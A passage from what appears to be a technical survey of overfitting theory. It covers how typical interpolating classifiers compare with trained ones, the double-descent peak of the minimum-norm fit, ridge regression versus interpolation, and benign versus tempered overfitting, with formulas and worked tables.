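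The gain can be larger when the models differ in more than their nullspace parts. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) considers ridge regressions that each use their own random features of the same inputs. Averaging E of these regressions divides the variance due to the choice of features by E. As E grows, the average approaches a single ridge regression on the original inputs, with a different penalty.

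### Classifiers that fit every training point

The typical exact fit is easier to define for linear classifiers, which predict a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of xᵀθ. Only the direction of θ affects the prediction, so every classifier can be scaled to length 1. Those that classify all the training points correctly form a region of the unit sphere with finite area, so one can sample from it uniformly.

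In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) drew 10,000 classifiers from those that fit 350 training images of 784 pixels each, and tested each classifier on 5,000 other images. For handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, nearly all the classifiers were at least 95% accurate. For shirts and trousers from a similar set of clothing images, about 60% reached 95%, and nearly all reached 92%.

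Theisen and colleagues also found bad classifiers by adding artificial training points, built from the real inputs with the signs reversed, and fitting the real and artificial points together. These classifiers got every real training image right and almost every test image wrong, but random sampling essentially never produced one. Theisen and colleagues concluded that bounds on the worst exact fit are a poor guide to how a typical one performs.

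Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, bounded the error of any classifier that fits the training data. They counted a classifier as fitting even if training points lay on the wrong side of the boundary by up to a set distance (a negative margin). In a calculation with about 438 samples per feature, the bounds allowed a broad range of errors, and the classifier found by a linear program had an error near the low end of that range. The bounds don't determine where in the range most fitting classifiers lie.

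Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, settle that question for two models of the data. In both, θ* is a unit vector and a fixed number λ sets the strength of the signal:

- In the Gaussian mixture, the two labels are equally likely, and an input with label y is yθ*√λ plus isotropic Gaussian noise. The inputs thus form two clouds centred at distance √λ from the origin.
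- In the logistic model, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−√λ xᵀθ*)).

A classifier θ fits if yᵢxᵢᵀθ ≥ κ for every training point, where κ is the margin and κ = 0 means ordinary correct classification. Accuracy on new points depends only on the overlap θᵀθ*, the cosine of the angle between the classifier and the true direction. In the mixture, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √λ times the overlap. With λ = 1, the error rate is 50% at overlap 0 and 15.9% at overlap 1.

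Their theorem applies when n and d grow together with n/d held at a sufficiently small constant, so features greatly outnumber samples. How small depends on λ and, for positive margins, on κ. It gives the fraction of fitting classifiers at each overlap x, on an exponential scale in d, through the function

F(x) = inf over q of { (n/d) E log H(h) + q/(2(1 − q)) + ½ log[(1 − x²)(1 − q)] },

where h = (κ − xS − Z√((1 − x²)q)) / √((1 − x²)(1 − q)).

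Here q runs from 0 up to 1, and H(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds h. S is a point's label times its component along θ*, Z is an independent standard normal variable, and E averages over both. At the solution, q is the overlap between two randomly drawn fitting classifiers with their components along θ* removed. If F is largest at x*, the fraction of fitting classifiers with overlap near x is approximately exp(−d[F(x*) − F(x)]). This is a large-deviation principle, a result about how fast the share of unusual classifiers shrinks as d grows. It holds with probability approaching 1 over the training data, for overlaps away from −1 and 1.

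F combines two opposing effects. The term ½ log(1 − x²) reflects geometry, since in high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to θ*. For d = 3,000 and x = 0.1, the corresponding factor (1 − x²)^(d/2) is about 3 in 10 million. The term with H reflects the data, because directions closer to θ* are more likely to fit all n points. When n/d is small, the training points are too few to outweigh the geometry, so x* stays close to zero.

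Chen and El Alaoui prove that the maximum is unique. All but an exponentially small fraction of fitting classifiers therefore have almost the same overlap x*, and so almost the same accuracy. Theisen and colleagues had conjectured this kind of concentration from their experiments but had proved it only for a simplified case.

### How the typical classifier compares with trained ones

Chen and El Alaoui then compared x* with the classifiers found by two practical algorithms. One is gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard smooth training objective for classifiers. The other is the linear program from Montanari and colleagues, which averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ and searches for the fitting classifier most aligned with that average. The simulations used d = 3,000, κ = 0 and λ = 1, with n/d ranging from 0.01 to 1 and 20 fresh data sets at each setting. Both algorithms found classifiers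 clearly closer to θ* than the typical one, at every ratio and in both data models. Nearly all fitting classifiers perform like the typical one, so only an exponentially small fraction do as well as those found by either algorithm.

In theory, too, the typical overlap is smaller than the linear program's when n/d is small. The typical overlap is at most of order n/d when κ ≤ 0, while Montanari and colleagues' results for the logistic model give the linear program an overlap of order √(n/d) for very negative margins.

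The nullspace explains a gap of this size. Whether θ fits depends only on Xθ, so the nullspace part of a random fitting classifier points in a random direction. When d is much larger than n, this part makes up nearly all of the classifier's length and contributes almost nothing to its overlap with θ*. At κ = 0, removing it and rescaling the row-space part to length 1 gives a classifier that still fits and has an overlap larger by a factor of about √(d/n). A classifier trained by gradient descent from zero has no nullspace part.

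When data are this scarce, a classifier can beat the typical one and still do little better than guessing. For the mixture with λ = 1, κ = 0 and n/d = 0.01, Chen and El Alaoui's equations give a typical overlap of about 0.008, or an error rate of 49.7%. The average of the yᵢxᵢ has an overlap of about 0.1 and an error rate of 46%, which is better but still much closer to guessing than to the 15.9% that knowledge of θ* would allow.

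The posterior mean was the closest to θ* of the methods compared. Its squared distance from θ* was half that of a single posterior draw, as in regression. But it was closer partly because it is shorter than the unit-length classifiers, and length does not affect classification accuracy.

### Why signal strength changes the answer

Chen and El Alaoui conclude that good interpolators are extremely rare, while Theisen and colleagues conclude that they are abundant. They disagree partly because they use different standards for "good". Theisen and colleagues compare the typical classifier with the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui compare it with the output of efficient algorithms. A typical classifier can easily perform better than the worst one but worse than one found by gradient descent.

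The typical error rate depends partly on how well the inputs predict the label. Theisen and colleagues scale every input to length 1 and assume that yᵢyⱼxᵢᵀxⱼ equals the same positive number ρ for every pair of points. The typical error rate is then about (1 − ρ)/(nρ), which goes to zero as n grows. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 350, it is 2.6%.

Chen and El Alaoui point out that this assumption requires a very strong signal. In the Gaussian mixture, the average correlation between points is roughly λ/(λ + d). For λ = 1 and d = 3,000 that is 0.0003, which is much smaller than the random variation between pairs. Keeping ρ fixed as d grows would require λ to grow in proportion to d. Putting the average correlation into the formula of Theisen and colleagues gives a typical error of d/(nλ), which is small only when λ is much larger than d/n. With ten features per sample and λ = 1, the formula gives 10,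 so the approximation fails there, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The two results describe different regimes. When the signal is fixed and there are few samples per feature (low n/d), a random exact fit performs poorly, and the rule for selecting among exact fits matters a great deal. As the signal gets stronger or n/d rises, random exact fits improve and the gap between them and the classifiers the algorithms find closes. The image results fit this pattern, since zeros and ones are easy to tell apart and 350 images for 784 pixels is not an extreme shortage.

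### When random interpolants are exactly right

The strongest case for the view that the optimiser doesn't matter comes from Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. They prove that, for some models, a randomly chosen interpolant has exactly zero error on new inputs once n passes a finite threshold. The theorem needs these conditions:

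- A fixed "teacher" function generates the labels without noise.
- At least one parameter setting of the trained model, the "student", reproduces the teacher exactly.
- The student is a real analytic function of its parameters and inputs, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and the teacher is a real analytic function of its inputs.
- The inputs have a probability density, and so does the random choice among interpolants.

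If the student has p parameters and the set of parameter settings that reproduce the teacher has dimension p₀, the threshold is at most p − p₀ + 1 samples.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Each new sample adds one equation, which removes a dimension from the set of wrong interpolants but none from the set of correct ones, because correct interpolants satisfy every equation the teacher can generate. Once the wrong set has fewer dimensions than the correct set, a randomly drawn interpolant is wrong with probability zero.

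In a deep linear network, many combinations of weight matrices give the same product. Because of this redundancy, Yoshida and colleagues can show that the threshold is at most one more than the number of parameters in the teacher, however large the student is. They tested this by guessing parameters at random and keeping those with a training loss below 0.01. With 1,000 such fits at each sample size, the test losses of networks with two, four and six layers were consistent with the bound. Random guessing was too slow for a small image network on MNIST, so they used Adam from 2,000 random starts. This is weaker evidence that the optimiser is irrelevant, although they report largely similar results with a gradient-free search method.

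Ordinary linear regression has no such redundancy. If Σ is invertible, only θ* reproduces the teacher, so p₀ = 0 and the bound is d + 1 samples. With that many samples, the model is no longer overparameterised and least squares has a single solution. The same limit applies to a deep linear network with d inputs, because its teacher also needs at least one parameter per input. Extra layers add parameter settings that compute the same function but provide no information about input directions missing from the training data. With fewer samples than features, a random exact fit still has a random error in those directions.

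## Theory of the minimum-norm fit and the peak near equal counts

Each data set has only one minimum-norm interpolant, so calculating its risk doesn't require choosing a distribution over exact fits. The risk still depends on which training inputs were drawn, but in large problems this dependence mostly averages out, and the excess risk is close to a value that depends only on γ, σ², Σ and θ*.

### The limit at a fixed ratio

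Classical statistics holds d fixed and lets n grow, which sends γ to zero and rules out overparameterisation. The theory of the minimum-norm fit instead lets n and d grow together while d/n approaches a fixed γ. Write r² for the squared length of θ*, and keep it constant as d grows. For isotropic features with independent entries and moderately light tails, Hastie and colleagues prove that when γ > 1

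bias → r²(1 − 1/γ) and variance → σ²/(γ − 1).

When γ < 1, least squares has one solution, no bias, and a variance that approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ).

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the bias formula follows from symmetry. The bias is ‖Πθ*‖², the squared length of the missing signal. Rotating the inputs does not change their distribution, so the nullspace is equally likely to point in any direction, and the average of ‖Πθ*‖² is the same for every θ* of length r. If θ* points along each of the d coordinate axes in turn, the d values of ‖Πθ*‖² add up to r² times the trace of Π. The trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is d − n here. Each value therefore averages r²(d − n)/d = r²(1 − 1/γ).

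The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of 1. The last column gives the limiting risk of ridge regression with the best penalty, calculated using another formula from Hastie and colleagues.

| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk of the minimum-norm fit | Excess risk of the best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
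| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For γ > 1, the minimum-norm fit has its lowest risk at γ = r/(r − σ), which is 2 in the example. It beats predicting zero only when γ exceeds r²/(r² − σ²), which is 4/3 in the example. If the noise variance is at least r², the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1.

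### Why the risk peaks near γ = 1

The peak comes from fitted noise. To fit the noise εᵢ in one label without changing the other n − 1 predictions, the coefficients have to move in a direction perpendicular to the other training inputs. Let hᵢ be the length of the part of xᵢ that is perpendicular to all of them. The shortest move that changes prediction i by εᵢ has length |εᵢ|/hᵢ, which is very large when xᵢ is almost a weighted sum of the other inputs. Because the noise values are independent, the expected squared length of all n moves combined is σ² times the sum of 1/hᵢ² over the samples.

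For isotropic Gaussian inputs, h² is distributed as a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, one for each dimension that the other inputs leave free. When d = n there is only one such dimension, and h is often close to zero. The average of 1/h² is 1/(d − n − 1) once d is at least n + 2. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, use this to get the exact expected excess risk for finite n and d:

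r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1).

With 200 samples and 220 features, the expected risk is 2.72, compared with 2.59 in the limit. The expected risk is infinite for d from n − 1 to n + 1, although the risk for any one data set is finite.

The small singular values of X discussed earlier explain the same behaviour, because the variance is σ² times the average of 1/u over the non-zero eigenvalues u of Σ̂. In the limit, these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory and fill the interval from (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)². The lower end is 0.002 at γ = 1.1, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 4.7 at γ = 10. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, point out that the gap between zero and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue vanishes at γ = 1 and is positive on either side. Gradient descent learns the directions with small eigenvalues last,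 so in their calculations the peak grows with training time and stopping early reduces it.

Adding features past γ = 1 lowers the variance because the model can spread its fit to the same labels over more coefficients. Hastie and colleagues show that the squared length of the minimum-norm fit approaches r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). In the example, it falls from 3.41 at γ = 1.1 to 0.75 at γ = 2 and 0.13 at γ = 10. The fit also loses signal, keeping on average only 1/γ of each true coefficient. As γ grows, the predictions approach zero and the risk approaches r².

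Researchers found this peak long before deep learning made it prominent. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace it to 1989 experiments by Vallet and colleagues on classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical account in 1990, and Duin plotted error curves with this peak for measured data in 2000. The name "double descent" dates from 2019, when Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal described test error that falls, rises to a peak where the model first fits the training data exactly, and then falls again. They also reported the pattern in random forests and two-layer neural networks. Not every method has a peak, since the linear support vector machine had none in Duin's experiments.

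### When the model leaves out relevant features

The table keeps r² fixed while γ changes, so each row describes a different learning problem. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) makes this point about risk curves for the minimum-norm fit. Adding features to a model of a fixed data set is different, because the features still left out also influence the labels.

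Hastie and colleagues treat this case for isotropic features. Let κ be the share of r² that belongs to the features in the model. The omitted features are independent of the included ones, so their contribution to the labels behaves like noise with variance r²(1 − κ). For γ > 1 the excess risk approaches

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²(1 − κ))/(γ − 1).

Adding a feature can now lower both bias and variance, and the lowest risk can occur at γ > 1, though the gain may be small. If 1 − κ = 1/(1 + γ), with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 as before, no model with γ < 1 has lower risk than predicting zero, and the best overparameterised model, at γ near 6, has a risk of 0.94.

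Belkin and colleagues add features in random order. Their example has 100 relevant features and 40 samples, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The average excess risk is 1 with no features and 1.68 with 20. It is infinite from 39 to 41 features, then falls to 3.0 with 50, 0.85 with 80 and 0.63 with all 100. The model with all 100 features interpolates the training data and has the lowest average excess risk of any model size.

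That conclusion depends on not knowing which features matter. Belkin and colleagues also consider adding features in order of importance, with the j-th true coefficient proportional to 1/j. The best model then has about 14 features and an excess risk of about 0.08, while the model with all 100 features has an excess risk of 0.63. Adding features past the peak is therefore a good substitute for poor feature selection, but it performs worse than good selection.

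### Features with unequal variances

When Σ is not the identity, the risk also depends on the direction of θ*. Let sⱼ be the feature variance along the j-th eigenvector of Σ, and bⱼ the component of θ* in that direction. On average, the minimum-norm fit keeps a share sⱼ/(sⱼ + μ) of bⱼ, where μ is the positive number that makes these shares add up to n. They must do so because the fit projects θ* onto an n-dimensional row space. Ridge regression with unlimited data and a penalty of μ would keep the same share of each component. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, accordingly interpret μ as a level of regularisation induced by the data.

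Two sums then determine the limiting risk:

A = Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ² μ²/(sⱼ + μ)² and D = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + μ)²,

R → A + (A + σ²) D/(n − D).

A is the error from shrinking the signal. The signal that the fit misses is also fitted as if it were noise, which is why A appears again next to σ². For isotropic features, μ = γ − 1 and the expression reduces to the earlier one. Hastie and colleagues, Wu and Xu, and Patil and colleagues derive equivalent formulas. Hastie and colleagues also give error bounds for finite n and d.

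Suppose there are 200 samples and 1,000 features, with variance 49 in 100 directions and variance 1 in the other 900. Then μ = 7, and the fit keeps seven-eighths of each coefficient in the high-variance directions and one-eighth in the others. Scale θ* so that predicting zero has an excess risk of 1, and let σ² = 0.25.

| Where the signal lies | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 high-variance directions | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
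| Any direction, with isotropic features instead | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| The 900 low-variance directions | 1.40 | 0.21 | 1.61 |

All three cases have γ = 5 and a nullspace of 800 dimensions. When θ* points in high-variance directions, the training inputs vary a lot along θ*, so little of the signal ends up in the nullspace. When θ* points in low-variance directions, the fit misses most of the signal and attributes some of it to the wrong features. The error from bias alone is then larger than the error from predicting zero.

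Hastie and colleagues describe a latent-space model in which this favourable alignment arises naturally. A small number k of hidden variables determines the label up to noise, and each observed feature is a weighted sum of those variables plus its own independent measurement error. The features then have high variance in k directions, and θ* lies entirely within their span. Each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same k variables, so the measurement errors average out as d grows. Beyond γ = 1 the risk keeps falling as γ grows. With k = 20, 400 samples, and labels that are an exact weighted sum of hidden variables with total variance 1, the formula gives an excess risk of about 0.027 at γ = 2 and 0.003 at γ = 10.

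### Ridge regression against interpolation

For isotropic features, the best ridge penalty is λ = γσ²/r². It is positive whenever the labels contain noise, so the best ridge fit has lower limiting risk than the minimum-norm fit at every γ. The table at the start of the section shows that the difference in risk is very large near the peak and almost zero at γ = 10, where most of the risk comes from signal the fit misses.

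The same penalty is best for any Σ if the entries of θ* are independent draws with mean zero and variance r²/d. If the draws and noise are Gaussian, the ridge fit with this penalty is the posterior mean from the previous section, and no other method has lower risk on average over θ*. λ can be tuned without knowing r² or σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each training label from a model fitted to the other training points. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features and a random θ*, choosing λ this way gives the same limiting risk as the best λ.

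The peak is a sign of too little regularisation. Patil and colleagues prove that the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as γ rises, for general Σ and θ*, even when test inputs come from a different population than the training inputs. Its risk curve therefore has no peak or second descent.

Interpolation compares better with ridge regression when θ* lines up with the high-variance directions. Wu and Xu show that if the labels have almost no noise and the signal is stronger where the features vary more, any positive penalty raises the risk and the best λ is negative. The estimator Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y is still defined for λ slightly below zero, and a negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage that μ measures. If the signal is stronger where the features vary less, a positive penalty helps even without noise.

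In the example with variances 49 and 1, when the signal lies in the high-variance directions and there is no noise, the best penalty is about −1.8, which lowers the risk from 0.029 to 0.012. With noise variance σ² = 0.25, the best penalty is about 4.4, and the risk falls from 0.24 to 0.19. Whether to regularise therefore depends on the noise level as well as the signal's direction. When the signal lies in the low-variance directions and there is no noise, the best penalty is so large that the fit predicts almost zero, and the risk falls from 1.40 to about 1.

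The best penalty can also be negative when the test population differs from the training population, even with isotropic training features. Patil and colleagues trained ridge regression to predict the digit in MNIST images, then removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 when they also removed the 2s.

In the latent-space model, Hastie and colleagues find that zero is the best non-negative penalty when γ is large, even with some label noise. Kobak and colleagues had seen something similar in gene data. This happens because measurement errors in the features add about d to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and comparatively little to the other entries. Ridge regression with λ = γ would add the same amount, nλ = d, so the minimum-norm fit already contains a substantial penalty. It still fits every label exactly,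 but mostly through measurement errors that differ in every new input.

Ridge regression and the minimum-norm fit are both spectral filters, which multiply the part of the labels along each singular vector of X by a function of the singular value s. The minimum-norm fit uses 1/s, and ridge uses s/(s² + nλ). *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) proves, for its class of models, that the best filter has lower risk than the minimum-norm fit. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that tuned ridge is the best continuous filter when the signal is spread over the positive eigenvalues of Σ in proportion to how many directions have each eigenvalue. For any other distribution of the signal, a better filter exists, whatever the value of λ.

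### Heavy tails and dependent samples

Most of these formulas assume independent samples, each a linear transformation of a vector with independent entries, which need not be Gaussian. Under suitable conditions, two feature distributions with the same mean and covariance give the same limiting risk, a property called universality. Hastie and colleagues prove one case, in which each feature is a nonlinear function of a random combination of fewer underlying variables. If the function has no linear part, the bias and variance approach the same limits as for independent features. *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime* (2026) reviews later extensions of universality to linear models with block dependence and to ridge regression with linearly dependent features.

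Universality needs features with finite variance. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) finds that the Gaussian formulas fail when the variance is infinite. Simulations and replica calculations, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, suggest that a different form of universality holds for these heavy-tailed features.

Even where the limit is correct, the risk for an individual data set can be far from it. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies how likely such deviations are. The random part of the minimum-norm risk depends on an average of 1/u over the eigenvalues, so a single eigenvalue near zero can make it very large. Ridge regression replaces 1/u with functions such as 1/(u + λ), which stay bounded.

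Dependence between samples can change the formulas. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) derives new formulas for training sets that contain altered copies of the same examples, with error bounds for finite n and d.

*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with Gaussian inputs and a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero, dependent or dissimilar samples can also produce several peaks. This happens because some samples do not vary at all in some directions. Suppose that 100 of 200 samples vary only in the first quarter of the features and the other 100 vary only in the remaining three quarters. The problem then splits into two separate regressions. The first has equal numbers of samples and features when d = 400 and the second when d = 133, so the risk peaks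 near γ = 2 and γ = 0.67. There is no peak at γ = 1 because neither regression is close to its own threshold there.

Huang and colleagues give a rule that locates the peaks from the pattern of zeros in the variances, even when the problem does not split cleanly. They observed extra peaks after augmenting a data set of 100 samples with copies whose features they had shuffled within small blocks. They also found two peaks when they pooled gene-expression data with less varied samples from a generative model. If every sample varies in every direction and the covariances share their eigenvectors, only the peak at γ = 1 remains, however much the variances differ between samples. They conjecture that this also holds when the eigenvectors differ.

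## Theory of when fitting noise does little harm

With isotropic features and a fixed ratio γ, fitted noise adds to the excess risk no matter how large n becomes. When features have unequal variances, the noise's contribution can shrink to zero as n grows, even though the fit reproduces every noisy label. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, named this benign overfitting and worked out which feature covariances allow it for the minimum-norm fit. Their bounds hold at finite n and for any number of features, even infinitely many, whereas the previous section's formulas describe a limit at fixed γ.

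### Two effective ranks and a cut-off

The theorem uses the feature variances sⱼ of the previous section, sorted so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. For a cut-off k, call the k directions with the highest variance the head and all the others the tail. Two effective ranks measure how many directions share the tail's variance:

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …).

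Both ranks equal the number of tail directions when all of those directions have the same variance, and are much smaller when a few account for most of the tail's variance. For example, a tail with one variance of 1 and 99 variances of 0.01 has 100 directions, but r_k is about 2 and R_k about 4.

The theorem sets the cut-off at k*, the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn. The constant b is greater than 1 and depends only on how often the features take extreme values. If k* is below a fixed fraction of n, the contribution of fitted noise to the excess risk is of order

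σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*).

Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form that holds with high probability, and a matching lower bound on the expected excess risk. If k* exceeds that fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². They assume the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the noise has mean zero at every input.

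The term k*/n comes from the learned directions and is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients with n samples. The term n/R_k* comes from the tail, which absorbs the noise. R_k* can't exceed the number of tail directions, so this term is small only if d is much larger than n. For isotropic features with γ ≥ b, k* is 0 and the expression is σ²/γ, which is close to the limit σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is large.

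### The ridge penalty built into the tail

To see how the tail absorbs noise, split each training input xᵢ into a head part hᵢ and a tail part tᵢ. The minimum-norm fit Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y depends on the matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are hᵢᵀhⱼ + tᵢᵀtⱼ. Let S be the sum of the tail variances. On the diagonal, tᵢᵀtᵢ averages S. Off the diagonal, tᵢᵀtⱼ averages zero and has a typical size of S/√R_k. When R_k is much larger than n, the tail parts of different samples are nearly perpendicular, and

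XXᵀ ≈ HHᵀ + S·I,

where H has the head parts as its rows. The condition r_k ≥ bn ensures that, with high probability, all n eigenvalues of the tail's contribution are within a constant factor of S.

Ridge regression on the head alone uses the same matrix, with nλ = S, so the head coefficients of the minimum-norm fit are approximately ridge coefficients, and the μ of the previous section is about S/n. In head direction j, the fit keeps a share nsⱼ/(nsⱼ + S) of the true coefficient. The measurement errors in the previous section's latent-space model had the same effect.

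A ridge fit leaves some error eᵢ on each training label, but an interpolant can't. The tail coefficients make up the difference. They are approximately

(e₁t₁ + … + eₙtₙ)/S.

At training input i, this vector adds about eᵢ to the prediction, because tᵢᵀtᵢ ≈ S and the other products are small. At a new input with tail part t, it adds Σᵢ eᵢtᵢᵀt/S. Each term has a mean square of eᵢ²/R_k, so if the errors are mostly noise, the sum has a mean square of about nσ²/R_k. The vector fits the n noise values using tail directions, in which a typical new input is nearly orthogonal to every training input.

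### A worked example

In an example with 100 samples, ten directions have variance 1 and 100,000 have variance 0.0001. The small variances add up to 10, so the fit keeps about 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of the signal in the ten high-variance directions. With k* = 10 and R₁₀ = 100,000, the variance term is σ²(10/100 + 100/100,000), or about 0.10σ², and almost all of it comes from estimating the ten coefficients in those directions.

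If each small variance rises to 0.01, their sum is 1,000, and only 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9%, of the signal remains. The number of small directions has not changed, but the cut-off k* probably has. With k = 0, the effective rank r₀ is 1,010, more than ten times n, so k* is 0 unless b exceeds 10. The tail then includes even the ten high-variance directions, R₀ is about 51,000, and the variance term drops to about 0.002σ². The heavier built-in penalty shrinks noise in the ten directions along with the signal.

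The table compares these estimates with the limiting formula from the previous section and adds a design with only 200 small directions. The signal lies entirely in the ten high-variance directions, and predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. The last column uses σ² = 0.25.

| Low-variance directions | Sum of their variances | Signal kept | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with variance 0.0001 | 10 | 90% | 0.09σ² | 0.03 |
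| 100,000 with variance 0.01 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.002σ² | 0.83 |
| 200 with variance 0.05 | 10 | 94% | 1.0σ² | 0.26 |

With 200 low-variance directions, the built-in penalty is about as strong as with 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, but there are too few directions to absorb 100 noise values with little effect on predictions. The theorem's expression, which is correct only up to constant factors, gives 0.6σ² for this design, while the limiting formula gives 1.0σ².

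A low variance term therefore does not guarantee a good fit. The design with variances of 0.01 has by far the lowest variance term and by far the highest risk. This matters when adding features. By the formulas above, adding 100,000 independent, irrelevant features of variance 0.01 to the 0.0001 design would cut the share of signal kept from about 91% to 9%. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) studies minimum-norm fits to two sources of inputs, separately and jointly, in both regression and classification.

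### What happens to the signal

Bartlett and colleagues bound the bias only loosely. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, give a sharper bound. In terms of the components bⱼ of θ*, the bias is at most of order

Σ_{j>k} sⱼbⱼ² + (S/n)² Σ_{j≤k} bⱼ²/sⱼ.

The first sum is the signal in the tail, all of which goes into the error. The second is the error from shrinking the head. In the 0.0001 design it equals (10/100)², or 1% of the signal. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove a lower bound of the same order under somewhat stronger assumptions, averaging over random signs for the true coefficients. Their upper bound does not need independent components. Barzilai and Shamir extend the same split, with most of the signal in a low-dimensional part and the noise in a part with many similar variances, to other norms and to non-Gaussian features.

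Tsigler and Bartlett also prove that a negative ridge penalty can reduce the bias without adding much variance when the variances drop sharply after the head and then level off. In the 0.01 design, setting nλ = −900 cancels most of the built-in penalty of 1,000. The fit no longer interpolates, but by the limiting formula it keeps 51% of the signal instead of 9%, and the excess risk falls from 0.83 to 0.31.

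### How narrow the conditions are

With the largest variance fixed at 1, the bounds guarantee that the excess risk vanishes only if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero as n grows. The first condition requires the variances to have a small sum, so that the built-in penalty leaves the signal intact. The other two require the variances to decay slowly, so that the noise is spread over many directions, but slower decay tends to make that sum larger.

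Suppose Σ is fixed, with infinitely many directions and variances proportional to j^(−p) for some p > 1. Then r_k is about k/(p − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is about b(p − 1)n. Because this cut-off is a fixed fraction of n, the harm from noise does not vanish as n grows. If p ≤ 1, the variances have no finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of the form 1/(j^p ln^q(j + 1)) allow benign overfitting only if p = 1 and q > 1.

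Even then, the improvement can be very slow. For p = 1 and q = 2, both terms of the variance bound fall roughly as 1/ln n, which is still about 0.07 with a million samples.

Benign overfitting can occur under much broader conditions when the number of features is finite but grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues take variances that decay exponentially and add the same small variance to each of d directions. Overfitting is then benign if and only if d grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. They consider this the more typical way benign overfitting arises. Their general upper and lower bounds leave a logarithmic gap in the condition on r₀. According to *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026), later work has identified necessary and sufficient conditions for the minimum-norm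 fit.

### Noise that does bounded harm

Excess risk can still stay bounded when these conditions fail. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by their excess risk as n grows without limit. The risk goes to zero in the benign case, settles at a positive value in the tempered case and grows without bound in the catastrophic case.

For the minimum-norm fit with variances proportional to j^(−p), they find that the contribution of noise to the excess risk approaches (p − 1)σ². This is half the noise variance when p = 1.5 and equals the noise variance when p = 2, which makes the total squared error on new data twice the unavoidable minimum. The factor p − 1 follows from the limiting formula, because D/n approaches 1 − 1/p for this spectrum and D/(n − D) therefore approaches p − 1.

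The result covers kernel machines with power-law spectra, including the Laplace kernel and the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks. The Gaussian kernel, whose variances decay much faster, is in the catastrophic class. These classifications assume a fixed input dimension as n grows, whereas most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow too. For the Laplace kernel, the limiting excess risk is inversely proportional to the input dimension, which partly reconciles the two sets of results. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) cites a proof that smooth kernels can't overfit benignly in a fixed dimension, but kernels with a sharp spike at each training point can.

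Neural networks also look tempered in experiments by Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, who trained a network to fit photographs of animals and vehicles with some labels randomly flipped. Flipping more labels led to more test errors, and this effect persisted as the training set grew. Stopping training early brought networks much closer to benign behaviour, but these networks had not fitted all the noise.

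### When the true relationship is not linear

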